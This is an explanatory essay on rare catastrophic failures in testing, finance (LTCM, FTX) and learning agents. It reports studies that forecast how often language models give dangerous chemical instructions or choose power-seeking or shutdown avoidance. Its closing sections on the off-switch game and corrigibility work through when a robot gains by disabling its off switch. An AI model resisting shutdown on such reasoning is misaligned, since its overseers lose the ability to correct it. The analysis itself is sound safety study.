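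This comparison is more informative than a count of deaths because serious injuries are more common. In the Waymo data to March 2026, which cover about 220 million miles, the reduction was 94 per cent, or 47 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 50. When 3 events are observed, the small-count counterpart of the rule of three puts an upper limit of 7.75 on the expected number. If the human figure is right, Waymo's true rate is therefore at most about 16 per cent of it, with 95 per cent confidence. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because human drivers at the national rate would cause only about three in 270 million miles. A single death in the test fleet would raise the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

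The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, Strigini (2025) defends the RAND argument on that condition. A developer who updates the software can't strictly count the miles driven by the old version, even if the update is probably an improvement. The record also doesn't show how safe the car is on other roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped beforehand.

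### Searching for failures

Testers can save time by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose 1 per cent of situations are dangerous, and an agent fails in one in 10,000 of these and never elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is one in a million, so random testing finds one failure per million runs on average. If testers draw half their runs from the dangerous situations, they find one per 20,000 runs on average. Dangerous situations are then 50 times as common in testing as in use, so testers divide the observed failure rate by 50 to estimate the overall rate, which again comes to one in a million.

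Testers must first know which situations are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, learned this from weaker but related agents, which fail more often. They used the pattern of those failures to choose tests for the stronger agent, and corrected the counts to keep the estimate unbiased. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this method found catastrophic failures and estimated failure rates in minutes to hours, while random testing took days.

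An unbiased estimate can still be misleading. If the strong agent has a weakness that the weaker ones did not show, the search may hardly ever test it. A failure there would receive a very large weight, which keeps the estimate right on average, but most searches would miss it and underestimate the failure rate. The average of a few heavy-tailed losses is usually too low for the same reason.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

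A language model may answer billions of requests a day, far more than its developers can test. If 1,000 test answers are all harmless, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent by the rule of three, or 3,000 harmful answers per million.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failure. A model's answers to the same request vary, and the request's elicitation probability is the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two requests that have produced only refusals may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use the highest probabilities among the tested requests to predict how high they will go among many more requests.

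They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that at high scores the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score often falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If p(n) is the highest probability to expect among n requests, the line implies

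−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k come from the fit. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, with a tenfold increase in requests. After two more such steps, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 requests is 1.7 per cent.

For the main experiment, which used Claude models from 2024, they generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

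Across all test sizes the figure was 72 per cent, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. The other 28 per cent of forecasts must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, underestimated it in 72 per cent, because it relied on typical requests to predict extreme ones.

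Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 different instructions for an assistant and forecast how likely it would be to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown under the worst of them. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors were 14 and 18 points when no test instruction had made the unwanted choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs the forecast. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it acts freely.

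Measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling can take many samples, since an output with a one-in-a-million chance appears about once in a million answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate each request's risk with less computation, then uses extreme value theory to estimate the risk from untested requests. If a share s of requests carries a risk above some limit, the chance that n requests include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is one in 100,000, that chance is 63 per cent for 100,000 requests.

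These forecasts depend on near misses, and some dangerous systems don't produce any. Foster and Young's imitator earns exactly 10 per cent above the safe return each year until the fund is gone, so his returns contain no large losses to extrapolate from. The forecasts also assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues checked them only for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of requests, without changing the kind of request, and they warn that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

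## Why did Long-Term Capital Management collapse?

A steady record also reassured the investors and lenders of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund that began trading in February 1994. Its head, John Meriwether, had led a celebrated group of bond traders at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, and its partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. The fund nearly tripled its investors' money in four years. In September 1998 it came within days of default, and fourteen of the firms that had traded with it took it over.

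The main official account is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. *Arbitrage*, the sociologist MacKenzie's chapter in a 2006 book, draws on interviews with the fund's partners and rival traders.

### Convergence trades

LTCM looked for similar assets whose prices had moved apart. It bought the cheaper asset, borrowed and sold the more expensive one, and waited for the prices to converge. If both prices rose or fell together, the gain on one side cancelled the loss on the other.

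Royal Dutch and Shell, for example, were two companies that shared the income of one oil business in a fixed ratio of 60 to 40. In 1997, Royal Dutch shares cost about 8 per cent more than this ratio implied. LTCM expected a change in British tax law to shrink the premium, so it bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch.

The profits on such trades are tiny compared with the sums involved. In one trade that MacKenzie describes, LTCM made $35 million on a position of $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent. But it had used only $100–125 million of its own capital, so it earned 28 to 35 per cent on that capital in eight months or less. Without borrowed money, the trade would hardly have been worth making.

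### From $4.8 billion to $400 million

After fees, the fund returned 19.9 per cent in its first eleven months, 42.8 per cent in 1995, 40.8 per cent in 1996 and just under 20 per cent in 1997. At the end of 1997 it paid $2.7 billion back to investors but kept its positions at about the same size, so its leverage rose by more than half.

| Date | Capital | Approximate leverage |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1997, before the payout | $7.5 billion | 17 |
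| 1 January 1998 | $4.8 billion | 27 |
| 31 July 1998 | $4.1 billion | 31 |
| 31 August 1998 | $2.3 billion | 54 |
| After the rescue in September (original owners' share) | $0.4 billion | – |

The leverage figures in the table assume that the fund's assets stayed between $125 billion and $130 billion. The President's Working Group reports leverage of more than 25, but it divides assets at the end of August by capital at the start of January. By the end of August, losses had roughly doubled the ratio of assets to capital. *Case Study*, a teaching text from the University of Houston, puts leverage at the start of 1998 at about 30, although its own figures of $5 billion in capital and $125 billion in debt give 26. Its figure of 27 per cent for the 1997 return may be before fees.

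On 17 August 1998, Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and devalued its currency. LTCM had little money in Russia, but investors around the world began to sell risky and hard-to-trade assets and buy the safest government bonds. In most of its trades, LTCM owned the riskier asset and had sold the safer one, so it lost money as the gap between their prices widened. It lost $550 million on 21 August alone and $1.8 billion over the month.

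LTCM had told its investors to expect far smaller losses. According to *Value at Risk*, which cites Jorion's work on the fund, LTCM said with 99 per cent confidence that it would not lose more than $105 million in a day or $480 million in a month. It put the standard deviation of its monthly result at $206 million. The August loss was almost nine times that. If monthly results followed a normal distribution, a loss that large would occur about once in 50 million billion years.

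By 21 September the fund was running out of cash. Two days later, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted a meeting at which fourteen firms agreed to invest about $3.6 billion for 90 per cent of the fund. The original owners' remaining tenth was worth about $400 million. A dollar invested at the start and left in the fund would have been worth about $2.87 at the end of 1997 and 24 cents after the rescue.

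### How losses force sales

At a leverage of 25, a 4 per cent fall in assets wipes out all the capital. Smaller falls are dangerous too, because they raise leverage. Suppose a fund with $100 of assets and $4 of capital loses 1 per cent of its assets. It now has $99 of assets and $3 of capital, a leverage of 33. To get back to 25, it must sell $24 of assets, nearly a quarter of them.

The effect of these sales depends on how many other funds hold the same assets. Suppose $24 of sales lowers the price by 0.1 per cent. If only one fund sells, it loses another 2.5 per cent of its capital, and the selling soon stops. If ten identical funds each sell this amount at once, the price falls by another 1 per cent and each fund loses another quarter of its capital, so they all have to sell again.

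By 1998, many firms were making many of the same trades as LTCM. Some had dealt with LTCM and worked out its trades from the half they saw, and others had found the same opportunities on their own. Traders had begun imitating Meriwether's group in the 1980s, when it was at Salomon. Richard Roll, who then ran research on mortgage securities at Goldman Sachs, told MacKenzie that less sophisticated traders watched what the group bought and adjusted their own models until the models also showed that buying it would be profitable. Their models then produced the same results as Salomon's, but this was no evidence that either was right.

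MacKenzie calls the overlapping positions of all these firms a "superportfolio". Its sale began before the Russian default. On 7 July, Salomon's new owners announced that they were closing its American arbitrage desk, and gave the job of selling its positions to a department that was not accountable for the losses. After the default, some hedge funds sold because they feared that investors would withdraw their money after a loss of 15 per cent, and some banks sold because their managers lost their nerve.

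Many banks also limited each trading desk's value at risk, a loss the desk should rarely exceed. When prices became more volatile, the calculated risk rose and the desk had to sell. MacKenzie suggests that new rules tying banks' required capital to this measure may have added to the pressure to sell. Jorion disputes this claim in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*.

A general flight to safe assets would have hurt LTCM even if nobody had copied it. To separate this effect from that of imitators' sales, MacKenzie looked for prices that the two should have moved differently. One is the swap spread, which is the fixed interest rate in contracts between banks minus the yield on government bonds. A flight to safety should widen the spread everywhere, while sales by LTCM's imitators should widen it only where they had bet that it would narrow.

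| Country | LTCM's bet on the spread | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Would narrow | 0.52% | 0.92% | +0.40 |
| United States | Would narrow | 0.41% | 0.64% | +0.23 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 0.34% | 0.41% | +0.07 |
| France | Would widen | 0.17% | 0.23% | +0.06 |

MacKenzie found price data for nine of LTCM's thirteen main positions. All nine moved as they would if a superportfolio were being sold, and five moved in ways that a flight to safety alone can't explain. The data came from JWM Partners, the firm that succeeded LTCM, whose partners had an interest in blaming the crowd. But the pattern in the swap spreads is hard to explain without such a sale.

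### Leverage, the risk model or a run?

If LTCM had kept the $2.7 billion it paid out, the same losses would have left it with about $3.1 billion in September, and its lenders would have had less reason to panic. This supports the view of the President's Working Group that excessive leverage was the main problem. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report to Congress, adds that weak checks by banks and brokers let the fund become too large and too leveraged.

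MacKenzie objects that the five largest American investment banks also had an average leverage of 27 at the end of 1998. This comparison is weaker than it looks because banks have other income and sources of cash, and because LTCM's exposure to some market risks was, by the President's Working Group's estimate, several times that of the trading portfolios at major dealers.

It is harder to say that LTCM bet too much for its advantage, because its record suggested the opposite. Its return in 1997 was about 15 percentage points above the interest rate, and MacKenzie reports that the fund's volatility was only 11 per cent a year. With these figures, a Kelly investor using the leverage formula μ/σ² would have held positions about twelve times as large as LTCM's. But suppose a fund that otherwise earns 19 per cent a year sometimes loses 92 per cent in a year, as LTCM did in 1998. If such losses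 come more often than about once in 21 years, the fund's long-run growth is lower than that of cash at 5 per cent, and four good years are too few to show whether they come that often.

The argument that the leverage was too high therefore depends on showing that the risk model was wrong. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, concludes that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its risks. The partners did allow for error in their model. The correlations between their positions had been 0.1 or less over five years of data, but they used 0.3 in their analyses to be safe. They also tested the portfolio against imagined disasters, such as a stock market crash or a default by Italy. However, they had based their safety margins on figures from a calm period, and in the crisis the correlations rose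 to about 0.7.

Higher correlations explain only part of the loss. For thirteen equally risky positions, a rise in correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 makes the portfolio's swings about 1.4 times as large, but LTCM lost almost nine standard deviations in August. The individual price moves must also have been much larger than the model allowed. LTCM had assumed that the American swap spread would typically move by 0.15 percentage points in a year, but it moved by 0.23 in about ten weeks.

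A third explanation is that the fund's trading partners started a run on it. At the end of August, LTCM had about $4 billion of working capital, including unused credit, and needed only $2.1 billion to finance its positions. On 2 September Meriwether wrote to investors about the losses and invited them to invest more. The letter was on the internet within minutes. That day the price of LTCM's hurricane bonds, whose value depends on storm damage, fell by 20 per cent, even though hurricanes had not become more likely.

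LTCM and its trading partners passed collateral back and forth as prices changed. Few trades were taking place, so the partners could choose from a wide range of plausible prices, and they chose ones that made LTCM hand over as much collateral as possible before it failed. This cost the fund around $1 billion on its share index options alone, about half of what it lost in September.

Some of the trades later became profitable. The premium on Royal Dutch shares passed 17 per cent during the crisis and disappeared in the spring of 2001. An investor who had bet on its disappearance when it was 8 per cent would have made money, but only if she could first survive a loss of about 8 cents for every dollar of shares on each side of the trade. LTCM could not have waited that long, since its lenders could demand collateral every day.

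LTCM lost $2.5 billion between January and the end of August, before the run began, and about $1.9 billion afterwards. The run caused the final collapse, but it can't explain why a fund that expected to lose no more than $480 million in a month had already lost more than half its capital. The best explanation of that earlier loss is high leverage combined with a risk model that left out the behaviour of other investors with the same positions.

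### August 2007

The Russian default makes it hard to isolate the effect of crowding in 1998. August 2007 is a clearer case. In the week of 6 August, several hedge funds that used computer models to buy some shares and sell others short suffered record losses. In an early paper on the episode, Khandani and Lo quote the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such move has a probability of about 3 in 10^138, so a flaw in the models is a more likely explanation than an extraordinarily rare market event.

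Because the funds did not publish their holdings, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated portfolios built on five common ways of ranking shares, such as comparing a company's price with its book value. The simulated returns suggest that funds were already unwinding such portfolios in July. Khandani and Lo identify a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. From 8 August, traders who normally buy when others need to sell withdrew for a time, which made the falls worse.

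The simulated portfolios regained much of their loss on Friday 10 August. A fund that cut its positions on Thursday to satisfy its lenders made its losses permanent, while one with less leverage could wait a day. Khandani and Lo call their account a conjecture because they infer the selling from prices and trades. If they are right, crowding and leverage can cause extreme losses without a shock on the scale of a Russian default.

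### The optimiser's curse

Crowding explains why many funds lost money together, but not why careful people so often choose the positions whose risks they have underestimated. Part of the explanation is a statistical effect that the decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose a manager must choose one of ten projects, each worth 100. She doesn't know this, but has an estimate for each project that is right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10. She picks the project with the highest estimate. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so she expects the project to be worth about 115 when it is worth 100. None of the ten estimates is biased, but by picking the highest she has selected the one with the largest error in the project's favor. With a hundred projects, she would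 expect about 125.

If the projects differ in value, the one with the highest estimate is usually fairly good, but its estimate is still too high on average. A careful search increases this overestimate because it covers more options. The curse also biases an optimiser towards the options it understands least, because their estimates have the largest errors.

An investor who uses the same estimates to pick a strategy and to set her stake is likely to overestimate the strategy's return and then bet too much on it. Suppose ten strategies each earn 2 per cent a year above the interest rate with a volatility of 10 per cent, and she has 25 years of independent data on each. The best leverage, the Kelly fraction, is 2, which adds 2 per cent a year to her growth. But the estimated returns have a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the best-looking strategy appears to earn about 5.1 per cent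 above the interest rate. She uses a leverage of 5.1 and expects her wealth to grow 12.9 per cent a year faster than the interest rate. It grows 2.7 per cent a year slower, because she is staking more than twice the Kelly fraction.

Estimates of risk have the same problem. If ten strategies all have a volatility of 10 per cent and an investor measures it from two years of monthly returns, the lowest of the ten measurements averages a little under 8 per cent. Jorion criticises LTCM for using the same estimates of volatility and correlation to choose its positions and to measure their risk. This method favours trades that looked safe in recent data, which he notes include bets against extreme events, similar to selling options. LTCM also sold options outright, as five-year insurance against swings in share prices. It did so because buyers were paying for a yearly volatility of 20 per cent or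 more, when the American index's recent volatility had been 10 to 13 per cent.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with one's prior belief, as the Bayesian bettor does. If the manager already knows that such projects are all worth about the same, she should move the ten estimates almost all the way back to their average. The project she chooses will then, on average, be worth as much as she expects, however many she compares. The correction depends on how accurate her prior belief and her estimate of the size of the errors are, and in 1998 most traders had based both on the same few years of data.

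### FTX and stakes above Kelly

LTCM's partners thought they were being cautious, whereas Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, argued openly for staking more than Kelly's rule allows. In Twitter posts in December 2020, he imagined someone with $100,000 who can bet once, with a 10 per cent chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake is about $10,000. He wrote that he would bet more like $50,000 because he meant to give his money away, so its value to him was closer to linear than logarithmic.

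This bet is less reckless than it sounds. If someone could repeat it, staking half her wealth each time would multiply her wealth by about 1.26 a round in the long run, compared with 1.81 at the Kelly stake. Growth would stop only at a stake of about 62 per cent. The prize is so large that wealth still grows at five times the Kelly stake, whereas on a coin with a small advantage even twice the Kelly stake stops growth.

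Under strictly linear utility, however, Bankman-Fried should have bet the whole $100,000. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. With some reservations, he was willing to keep playing. After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.22 times its starting value, and the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

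Near-linear utility is easier to defend for a small donor than for a man who planned to give billions to a few causes and would have supplied much of their budgets. When he failed, charities that relied on his grants lost their funding at the same time, so their losses did not average out as they might have with many independent donors.

None of this caused the fraud. Kelly's rule and its rivals are about how much of one's own wealth to stake, and linear utility does not justify staking other people's. Bankman-Fried secretly let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars that FTX's customers had deposited for safekeeping. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay. An exchange that held all its deposits could have met every withdrawal, whatever its owner thought about Kelly. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in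 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

His attitude to risk may still have made the theft more tempting. Someone who values every dollar equally sees less reason to keep a reserve. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at his trial that he had talked about accepting a coin toss that would destroy the world if he lost, as long as winning made it more than twice as good. But an honest expected-value calculation would have counted the customers' losses as well as his own.

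As with some of LTCM's trades, many of FTX's assets later rose in price. The bankruptcy plan promised most customers more than the full dollar value of their claims, but it valued those claims at November 2022 prices, so customers who had held Bitcoin missed most of its later rise.

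## Where does the financial analogy fail for learning agents?

FTX could promise most customers the dollar value of their claims in its bankruptcy plan because dollars are interchangeable, whereas nobody can give a patient back a nerve that a surgical robot has cut. Betting theory also assumes that a player can see her reserve, choose her stake, play many rounds and bear her own losses, but a learning agent may be able to do none of these.

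### Hidden reserves and fixed stakes

A gambler can count her money, and she knows that the game ends when none is left. The delivery robot on the direct route has no comparable measure of how close it is to ruin, and it learns little from each success. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a learner sees whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was.

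Investors can have the same difficulty. LTCM's partners knew how much capital they had, but not how much of it their counterparties would demand in a crisis. Designers can also give an agent a reserve, as doctors do when they agree to end a trial once its score falls to a threshold. Such a score gives a warning only if small harms usually come before large ones. Plaut and colleagues wrote in 2025 that someone who has recovered from serious food poisoning may be more careful with food, but that their theory does not yet cover this kind of learning.

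A Kelly bettor responds to a risky bet by staking less, and if she stakes only a fifth of her wealth each time, she never loses everything. Some actions can't be scaled down this way. A surgeon can't make a fifth of an incision, and a car either overtakes a lorry or stays behind it. An agent can take such an action less often, but each loss is just as large when it happens. If the delivery robot took the direct route on one trip in ten, its median life would rise from about 69 trips to about 690, but it would still eventually be destroyed.

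Designers can sometimes reduce the stake from outside the agent, by releasing a surgical robot in one hospital before selling it to a thousand, or by limiting a car's speed. The staged release protects the other hospitals, but the first patient still faces the whole risk.

An agent that can't shrink its losses must make its risks fall quickly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 in round 2, 1/3 in round 3, and 1/t in round t. Over 1,000 rounds the average risk is only about 0.65 per cent a round, and it keeps falling towards zero as the game goes on. But the chance of surviving all 1,000 rounds is

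1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 999/1,000 = 1/1,000.

Most learning theory requires only that regret per round tend to zero, and this agent's average risk also tends to zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total probability of catastrophe to be small, not just the average.

### When no option is safe

A player who maximises expected log wealth refuses any bet that could take everything she has. This rule is useful if she can decline to play. But suppose a robot's direct route destroys it once in 100 trips and its safe route once in a million. If destruction counts as zero wealth, both routes have an expected log wealth of minus infinity, so the rule can't rank them. Staying in the depot also scores minus infinity if a fire there could destroy the robot.

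The repair is to take the logarithm of the probability of survival instead of the logarithm of wealth. In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, each action has a payoff μ, which is the probability that it avoids catastrophe if none has happened so far. The agent's aim is to maximise the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, as they did for Kelly's gambler. A trip on the direct route adds ln 0.99, or about −0.01, and a trip on the safe route adds about −0.000001. Only an action that is certain to end in catastrophe scores minus infinity.

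The new objective includes only safety. If the depot is a little safer than the road, a robot that maximises this product never makes a delivery. Some other part of the objective has to set how much risk to accept for a delivery, and Kelly's rule can't determine that amount.

### Choices that come only once

Kelly's and Breiman's theorems are about long series of bets, but a doctor decides only once whether to operate on a particular patient. One reply is that different decisions also form a series. An agent that makes 20 unrelated decisions, each with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, has only a 36 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Its designers might therefore reject the policy that produced these decisions, even if they would approve each one separately.

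This is a good reason to add up risks across decisions, but an expected-utility maximiser can do that too, so it doesn't justify maximising log wealth. And if a decision really is the last one, there is no long run over which its growth rate would apply.

### The agent that tries everything

A bettor can walk away from a game she doesn't understand, unlike the agent Cohen and colleagues studied, which has to keep investigating.

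They consider agents that become optimal in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a program could calculate. "Optimal" here means only that, as time passes, the agent's expected future reward approaches that of the best policy from wherever the agent then is, so an agent already in Hell meets this standard.

The theorem's one assumption about the agent's actual environment, called the No Heaven Assumption, is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards for ever. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent may still receive a reward of 1 from time to time.

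Suppose that the agent keeps passing a tunnel and has entered it 100 times without finding anything. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which the 101st visit leads to maximal rewards for ever. If the agent never goes in again, it will always fall short of the optimum in that world, and its guarantee is broken. It must therefore go in a 101st time, and by the same argument a 102nd time, and so on without end. (An agent that already received nearly maximal rewards would have nothing to gain from the tunnel, which is why the proof needs the No Heaven Assumption.) If every visit has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n visits is at most

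(1 − ε)^n,

which tends to zero.

The agent avoids destruction only if it eventually runs out of recognisable opportunities to do anything that dangerous. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer reach any dangerous state. So with probability 1, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. By the same proof, any other event, including the death of a bystander, either happens or becomes something the agent can no longer bring about.

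The theorem gives no time limit, so if ε is one in a trillion, the agent may outlast its builders. It also assumes that the agent is asymptotically optimal, which no designer needs to promise. Few people would want a robot to do well in a world invented to reward the 101st visit to an empty tunnel. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it, so he did not meet the standard of asymptotic optimality.

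A Bayesian agent can also decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives nothing until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it will never give anything. The agent discounts rewards by 10 per cent a round. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if it tries the action in round 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in a dangerous world.

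### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need something like parenting, just as parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all its exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. Its prior beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so it defers less and less often. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

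Mentee was tested on a simulated grid of 100 squares. Each square had a one in five chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points a step forever, and the same chance of holding a dispenser that usually gave one point. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps.

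Despite its guarantee, Mentee can still enter a trap by acting on its own mistaken beliefs. The guarantee then compares its performance only with that of a mentor in the same trap.

Plaut and colleagues (2024) give a stronger guarantee, but they first prove that a mentor alone is not enough. A long list of situations can be divided into many small groups, where knowing the right action in one group doesn't help an agent find the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks the mentor must then guess in most groups. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long run the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

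The agent therefore needs to be able to carry advice from one situation to a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. If x and x′ are two situations, then following the mentor's advice for x′ in situation x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number. In the example from their 2025 paper, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. The mentor's behaviour must also be simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless.

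The algorithm runs an ordinary learner that predicts what the mentor would do. The agent acts on a prediction only if it has seen the mentor choose the same action in a situation within distance ε of the current one. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. A wrong prediction can then add at most L × ε to the risk of catastrophe, and the ordinary learner makes few wrong predictions. As the planned length of the run grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks tends to zero, and so does the total probability of catastrophe that the agent adds to the mentor's own.

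The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards. One mistake can leave an agent in a worse position for the rest of the run, so the resulting loss grows with the length of the run. But the total probability of such mistakes is so small that the average loss per round still tends to zero. Plaut and colleagues measure this loss against a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent in Hell no longer counts as a success. In "Heaven or Hell", one answer from a mentor who knows the way can be enough to get the agent to Heaven.

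The agent may have to ask very often, however. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions in T rounds grows like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Ignoring constant factors, an agent would ask for help in about 3 per cent of a million rounds if n is 1, 10 per cent if n is 2, and 53 per cent if n is 10. By comparison, a camera image contains thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It relies on perfect measurements of how similar two situations are, and recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is an open problem in machine learning.

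A mentor's help differs from outside capital in timing and scope. Shareholders who cover a company's deficit pay after the loss, and their money can cover any kind of loss equally well. A mentor has to step in before the mistake and is useful only in situations the mentor understands. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe, the guarantee allows the agent to cause one too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use an agent at all where nobody can act as a safe mentor.

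Reinsurance is a closer comparison, because an insurer must recognise which business is dangerous before it buys cover, just as an agent must recognise an unfamiliar situation before it asks a mentor for help. Reinsurance and mentoring can also both run short when everyone needs them at once. If 10,000 delivery robots each ask for help 1 per cent of the time, 100 mentors can answer them on an average day. During a flood, every street is unfamiliar and all 10,000 robots ask at once, which is far more than 100 mentors can handle.

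### Who bears the loss?

A gambler who goes broke loses her own money first, so a rule that protects her reserve protects the person most at risk. Even in finance, this is not always the case. Foster and Young's imitator keeps his fees when the fund fails, and a ruined insurer leaves its policyholders' claims unpaid.

Unlike a ruined gambler, a learning agent may usually be able to continue after a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues' examples of catastrophe include serious medical errors, discriminatory sentencing and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A program that recommends an unjust sentence is as able to handle the next case as it was before.

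Suppose that on the direct route the delivery robot is in no danger and earns 90 points on every trip, but has a 1 per cent chance each time of injuring a pedestrian. The formulas for ruin don't capture this harm, because the robot's reserve never falls. A longer horizon doesn't help either, since the robot can carry on after every injury. The safe route earns 40 points in the time of one direct trip. If the designers subtract C points for each injury, the direct route earns 90 − C/100 points on average, so the robot will choose the safe route only if C is more than 5,000.

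The penalty has an effect only if somebody notices and reports the injuries. It also allows enough deliveries to make up for an injury. A fixed limit on the risk to others avoids this trade-off, but someone has to choose the limit. In the medical trial, an ethics committee chooses it. Insurance regulators have a similar task when they require companies to hold capital to protect policyholders.

### Would the agent resist being switched off?

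Teaching an agent to avoid its own ruin can create a new danger, because the agent may count shutdown as ruin and try to prevent it. Cohen and colleagues leave the meaning of destruction open, but suggest it could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Switching off an agent fits both descriptions. In the bandit algorithm of Veroutis and Godin, the agent maximises its expected gain minus λ times its probability of ruin. If shutdown counted as ruin, an agent with this objective would give up as much as λ units of expected gain to prevent a shutdown that was otherwise certain.

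Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves without being taught to, because a system that is off can't pursue its goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replied in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that this tendency depends on how sure the system is about what people want.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If it acts without waiting for her, the expected value is 2. If it waits and the owner knows which case it is, she allows a good action and switches the robot off before a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot therefore does better if it doesn't disable its off switch. This is still true if the owner judges wrongly one time in ten, which lowers the expected value of waiting to 5.

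The argument weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9. Waiting for an owner who is wrong one time in ten is worth 8.5, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. The argument also assumes that the robot cares only about the value to its owner. A robot that adds a penalty for its own ruin has another reason to disable the switch, however uncertain it is.

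Designers could instead leave shutdown out of the definition of ruin. In the product of survival probabilities, they could give every round after a shutdown a payoff of 1, since an agent that is off causes no catastrophe. But the agent would then have a reason to switch itself off at once. *Corrigibility* (Nate Soares and colleagues, 2015) describes this dilemma, in which an agent resists shutdown if it values being shut down too little and seeks shutdown if it values it too much. The conflict is much smaller for an agent that minimises harm to others within a job that people can end at any time, but there is not yet a generally accepted way to specify such a goal.

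### Many copies of one model

Pooling reduces risk only when the members' outcomes are at least partly independent. Copies of one model had the same training, so a situation that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious error on any day. If the errors are independent, about 100 copies fail each day, and the number is nearly always between 70 and 130. If one shared flaw causes all the errors, the average is the same, but all 10,000 copies fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. An owner who can survive 130 failures in a day but not 10,000 is nearly always safe on a given day in the first case, but has an even chance of ruin within 69 days in the second.

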